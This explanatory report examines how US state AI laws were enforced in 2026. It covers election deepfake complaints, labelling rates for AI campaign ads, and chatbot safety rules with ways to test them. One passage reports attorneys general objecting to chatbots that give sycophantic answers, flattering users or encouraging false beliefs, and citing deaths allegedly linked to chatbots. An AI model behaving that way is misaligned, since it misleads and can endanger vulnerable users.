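Colorado's labelling period begins 90 days before the election. On 5 August, the first day of that period, State Senator Cathy Kipp filed a complaint about a video from the Independence Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposed a tax measure she had sponsored. Wilson (2026) reported in *State Senator Tests Colorado’s ‘Deepfake Disclosure’ Law* that the video showed Kipp as a grocery cashier refusing to hand over a customer's change. A small AI label appeared for about three seconds. According to Larkin, Colorado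 requires the label to be at least as large as any other text in the video, so this one would probably have failed.

Focal News' *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (2026) reported on 25 November, three weeks after the election, that a hearing officer had dismissed the complaint because the video was parody and satire. The size of the label therefore did not matter. Two other deepfake complaints were still awaiting review.

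Walker (2026), in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*, reported that Texas State Representative Vikki Goodwin filed a criminal complaint in September against her opponent, Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick. His campaign had run AI-generated ads that showed her at a football game in a shirt reading "taxes" instead of "Texas". The state's ban covers the 30 days before an election, and Goodwin argued that these should be counted back from the start of early voting. Patrick's campaign removed the ads and called them an obvious parody.

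Mississippi's attorney general, Lynn Fitch, got the quickest result. On the morning of 23 October, 11 days before the election, Fitch's office told the Senate candidate Scott Colom that his AI-generated ads appeared to break the state's deepfake law, and warned that it might seek an injunction. Colom said the same day that he would delete them (Arrington, 2026, *AG warns Colom to pull A.I. ads or face injunction*), so no court had to decide whether they were illegal.

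Threats from opponents had less effect. In Wisconsin, lawyers for the Democratic candidate Rebecca Cooke sent Representative Derrick Van Orden a cease-and-desist letter over a video in which an AI copy of Cooke praises corruption. He answered with an AI-generated duck yelling "cease and desist". A Democratic candidate for North Carolina's state senate sent a similar letter, although the state has no law on AI in campaign ads.

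None of these accounts describes a conviction under an election deepfake law, so Larkin's finding has changed less than one might expect from the number of complaints. In Oregon, Colorado and Texas, the complaint came from a politician, usually one with an interest in the outcome. A deepfake in a race where nobody has the time or money to complain may go unnoticed. Most of the complaints concerned exaggerated videos, for which satire is an obvious defence, and the Colorado complaint was dismissed on that ground. These cases don't show how the laws would work against a realistic fake confession.

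### Sexual deepfakes and images of children

Most deepfake laws concern sexual material, and their use is harder to count. Arkansas, for example, added AI-generated images to its existing offences against child sexual abuse material. Court statistics there may not show whether a convicted defendant used a camera or an image generator. Compiling a national total would mean reading the charging documents in every state and excluding federal cases.

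The 1.5 million tips about AI-generated abuse material in 2025 show how much material investigators may have to examine. They don't measure how often prosecutors use the state laws, because one person can be the subject of many tips, and a tip may lead to a federal case or to no case.

Prosecutors probably use the laws on sexual deepfakes more often than the election laws, because victims can go to the police at any time of year, satire will rarely help the defendant, and labels make no difference. The lack of election prosecutions is therefore a poor guide to how often these laws are used. How much more often depends on whether the police can identify whoever made the image, and the new statutes don't make that easier.

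### Attorneys general and chatbots

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to the main chatbot companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, xAI and Character.AI. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reported that the letter cited at least six deaths allegedly linked to chatbots, including two teenage suicides and a murder-suicide. The attorneys general also complained of "sycophantic and delusional" answers, which flatter users or encourage false beliefs.

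The attorneys general wanted companies to test their chatbots more, set up recall procedures and separate safety decisions from revenue decisions. They gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to commit to changes and asked them to arrange meetings with officials in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. An earlier letter from 44 attorneys general, sent in August, had raised concerns about child safety but made no specific demands.

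The December letter could not have rested mainly on AI laws. ConsumerAffairs names seven of the states involved, and only one of them, New York, was on the Future of Privacy Forum's list of five states with chatbot laws. An attorney general in Florida or West Virginia would probably have relied on consumer protection law to sue over a chatbot. The demands also go further than New York's and California's companion laws, neither of which requires a recall procedure, so even in those states a company could refuse some of the demands without breaking the chatbot law.

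A letter also can't compel anyone. OpenAI said it shared the concerns and was working on how ChatGPT recognises distress, while Microsoft, Google and Meta declined to comment. If a company changed its chatbot that winter, the letter would be only one possible reason, because the families' lawsuits and California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January, were putting pressure on the same companies at the time.

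Most deepfake laws punish the user of an image tool, so attorneys general have few AI laws they can use against its maker. Minnesota's nudification ban, which xAI is fighting in court, is an exception. Fitch's warning to Colom relied on a deepfake law, but it targeted a campaign, not the company whose software made the ads.

### Labels on campaign ads

The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, has the best figures on whether campaigns disclose their use of AI. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the project had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October 2026, and that more than 70% of them had no disclosure. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put the spending on ads made with AI at $187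 million.

Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains how the researchers built the list. They followed news reports about AI ads, searched for ads with an AI disclaimer, and had staff flag likely AI images in the television and online ads they already tracked. Spending figures are estimates from AdImpact, an advertising data firm. The researchers published the list several times, starting in May with 33 ads in Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*.

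The last column of the table is calculated from the published percentages. It assumes the researchers added ads to the list but never removed or reclassified any.

| List in 2026 | Ads | Spending | Share with an AI label | Share among newly added ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | 48% | – |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% | About 27% |
| 11 October | 220 | More than $137 million | 27% | About 15% |

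The share of ads with labels fell as the election approached. If state laws were the main reason for labelling, it should have risen, because most states require labels only in the 90 days before a vote, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. The researchers may have got better at spotting unlabelled ads, which would lower the share even if campaigns behaved the same. The later ads may also have run in states with weaker rules.

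The true share of labelled ads is probably below 27%. Labelled ads are easy to find by searching for disclaimers, but an unlabelled ad gets onto the list only if a journalist or researcher notices that it uses AI. Advertisers also spent less on the average labelled ad, since unlabelled ads made up 69% of the September list but 78% of the spending.

The 70% is not a rate of lawbreaking, because the law did not require a disclaimer on every ad. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that the ads ran in 34 states and that only 30 states require some kind of disclaimer. Even where a state has passed a law, it may not apply. Courts have blocked the laws in California and Hawaii, and Louisiana's leaves out candidates for federal office, according to *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (Kansas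 Press Association, 2026), an article by an AI policy scholar at the University of Denver. Texas bans some deepfakes shortly before an election but has no labelling rule, so an unlabelled ad there in August broke no disclosure law.

Whether an ad needs a label also depends on its content. Wesleyan's list includes ads that use AI in place of stock footage, such as a picture of a handshake. Most election deepfake laws don't cover such images, so a campaign usually doesn't have to label a generated picture of two imaginary voters shaking hands.

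To calculate a compliance rate from the list, researchers would have to check each ad's state, office, date and content against the law that applied. An unlabelled video of a Louisiana candidate for governor would count as a possible violation, but the same video of a candidate for Congress would not. A small team could check all 220 ads in a few weeks. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) links the missing disclosures to the patchwork of state laws. If this is right, ads should carry labels much more often in states with a labelling rule, but the national percentages can't show whether they do.

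### Chatbots and users in crisis

There is less evidence on how chatbots respond to suicidal users. Virginia's JCOTS concluded in August 2026 that commercial chatbots lacked independent, verifiable safety testing and incident reporting. It reviewed published research and interviewed experts and other interested parties but did not test any chatbots itself.

JCOTS cites more than 50 psychological crises linked to chatbots that the New York Times documented within a year. These cases show that serious harm can occur, but not how often. In a 2025 Pew survey, 64% of American teenagers used chatbots and 28% used them almost daily, so the newspaper's list could include nearly all the serious cases or a tiny fraction of them. A list of harmful conversations also leaves out those in which a chatbot gave a hotline number and the user called it.

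The crisis referral would be fairly easy to test. A researcher could send each chatbot the same set of messages, from an indirect remark about feeling like a burden to an explicit plan, and record whether it referred the user to a crisis service. JCOTS explains that chatbots can give different answers to the same message, so the researcher would have to send each message many times to detect a chatbot that omits the referral in, say, 5 of 100 trials.

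A fair test would include conversations that last for hours, not just single messages, because the families who are suing describe long relationships with the chatbot. It would record what the chatbot says after giving the hotline number, and would use accounts registered to adults and to minors. The test could show what the chatbot does, but not whether a referral gets a teenager to call the hotline. Researchers could not ethically study that by withholding the referral from real users at risk.

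### New York City's hiring law

The most useful precedent is New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers must have an independent auditor check such a tool for bias every year, publish the result and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can impose civil penalties on employers who don't comply. Because the law is a city ordinance, it would not belong in a count of state laws.

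The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in the audit, published in December 2025. The Comptroller found problems in how the department handled complaints, and errors in its reviews of companies' compliance.

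According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance. The department had found only one, though both figures come from a compliance website. The department's low count therefore reflected how it inspected more than how well employers complied. The same could be true of any state AI law with few recorded violations.

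The 17 instances are potential violations that nobody had proved, and one company can account for several. The audit was designed to judge the department, and its sample of 32 is too small to represent the city's employers. The audit therefore can't show that about half of those employers broke the law. It also can't show whether the law made hiring any fairer, since a company can publish its bias audit on time and keep using a biased tool.

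The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department agreed to most of them. If it carries those out, recorded violations should rise even if employers behave better.

Auditors could check compliance in New York partly because the law requires employers to publish information. Many state laws give outsiders less to check. According to Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal policy group, amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect on 1 January 2026 ban discriminatory uses of AI in employment and require employers to give notice that they use it. If the notice goes only to applicants and employees, a researcher would have to apply for jobs or survey people who had applied to check compliance.

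### What would show that a law had an effect

None of these measurements compares places with and without a law, or the same place before and after one, so none can show that a law had an effect. To measure the effect of a labelling law on election ads, a researcher would need the share of comparable ads that carried labels in states with and without the law, over at least two elections. Suppose the share rose from 20% to 50% in states that passed the law between the elections, and from 20% to 40% in states that did not. The researcher could then attribute about 10 percentage points of the 30-point rise to the law. The other 20 would have to come from something that affected both groups of states, such as a new rule on a large advertising platform.

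The five states that passed their first political deepfake laws in 2026 lack a reliable "before" figure for such a study, because campaigns made almost no use of AI ads in 2024. Wesleyan found less than $50,000 of spending on such ads in that whole election cycle. A comparison of 2026 with 2028 would work better, using states that pass their first labelling law between the two elections.

Labels may also do less than legislators hope. The Kansas Press Association's article describes a 2025 study with two experiments, in which 7,579 Americans saw misleading AI-generated images with or without warnings. People who saw a warning believed the posts less, but a label that only identified the image as AI-generated barely changed people's willingness to share it. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed NYU's Scott Babwah Brennen, who doubts that the AI-specific laws make much difference, partly because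 political ads seldom change voters' minds about candidates.

Chatbots raise the opposite problem, because a company may find it simpler to change its product for the whole country than for one state. If California's law led a company to add crisis referrals everywhere, a researcher comparing California with Ohio would find no difference and could wrongly conclude that the law had done nothing. A comparison over time would show the change but not whether the law or the lawsuits caused it. Internal company documents, which might come out in the San Francisco cases, would be better evidence of why a company acted.

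Washington State's chatbot law allows a clearer test because it requires hourly reminders for minors from 1 January 2027, while California and New York require reminders only every three hours. A researcher could run the same two-hour conversation from accounts registered to minors in all three states in December 2026 and January 2027. If the hourly reminder appeared only in Washington and only in January, the law would almost certainly be the reason. If it first appeared in January in all three states, the law would still be the most likely explanation, but the researcher would have to check whether the company had another reason to change its reminders that month.
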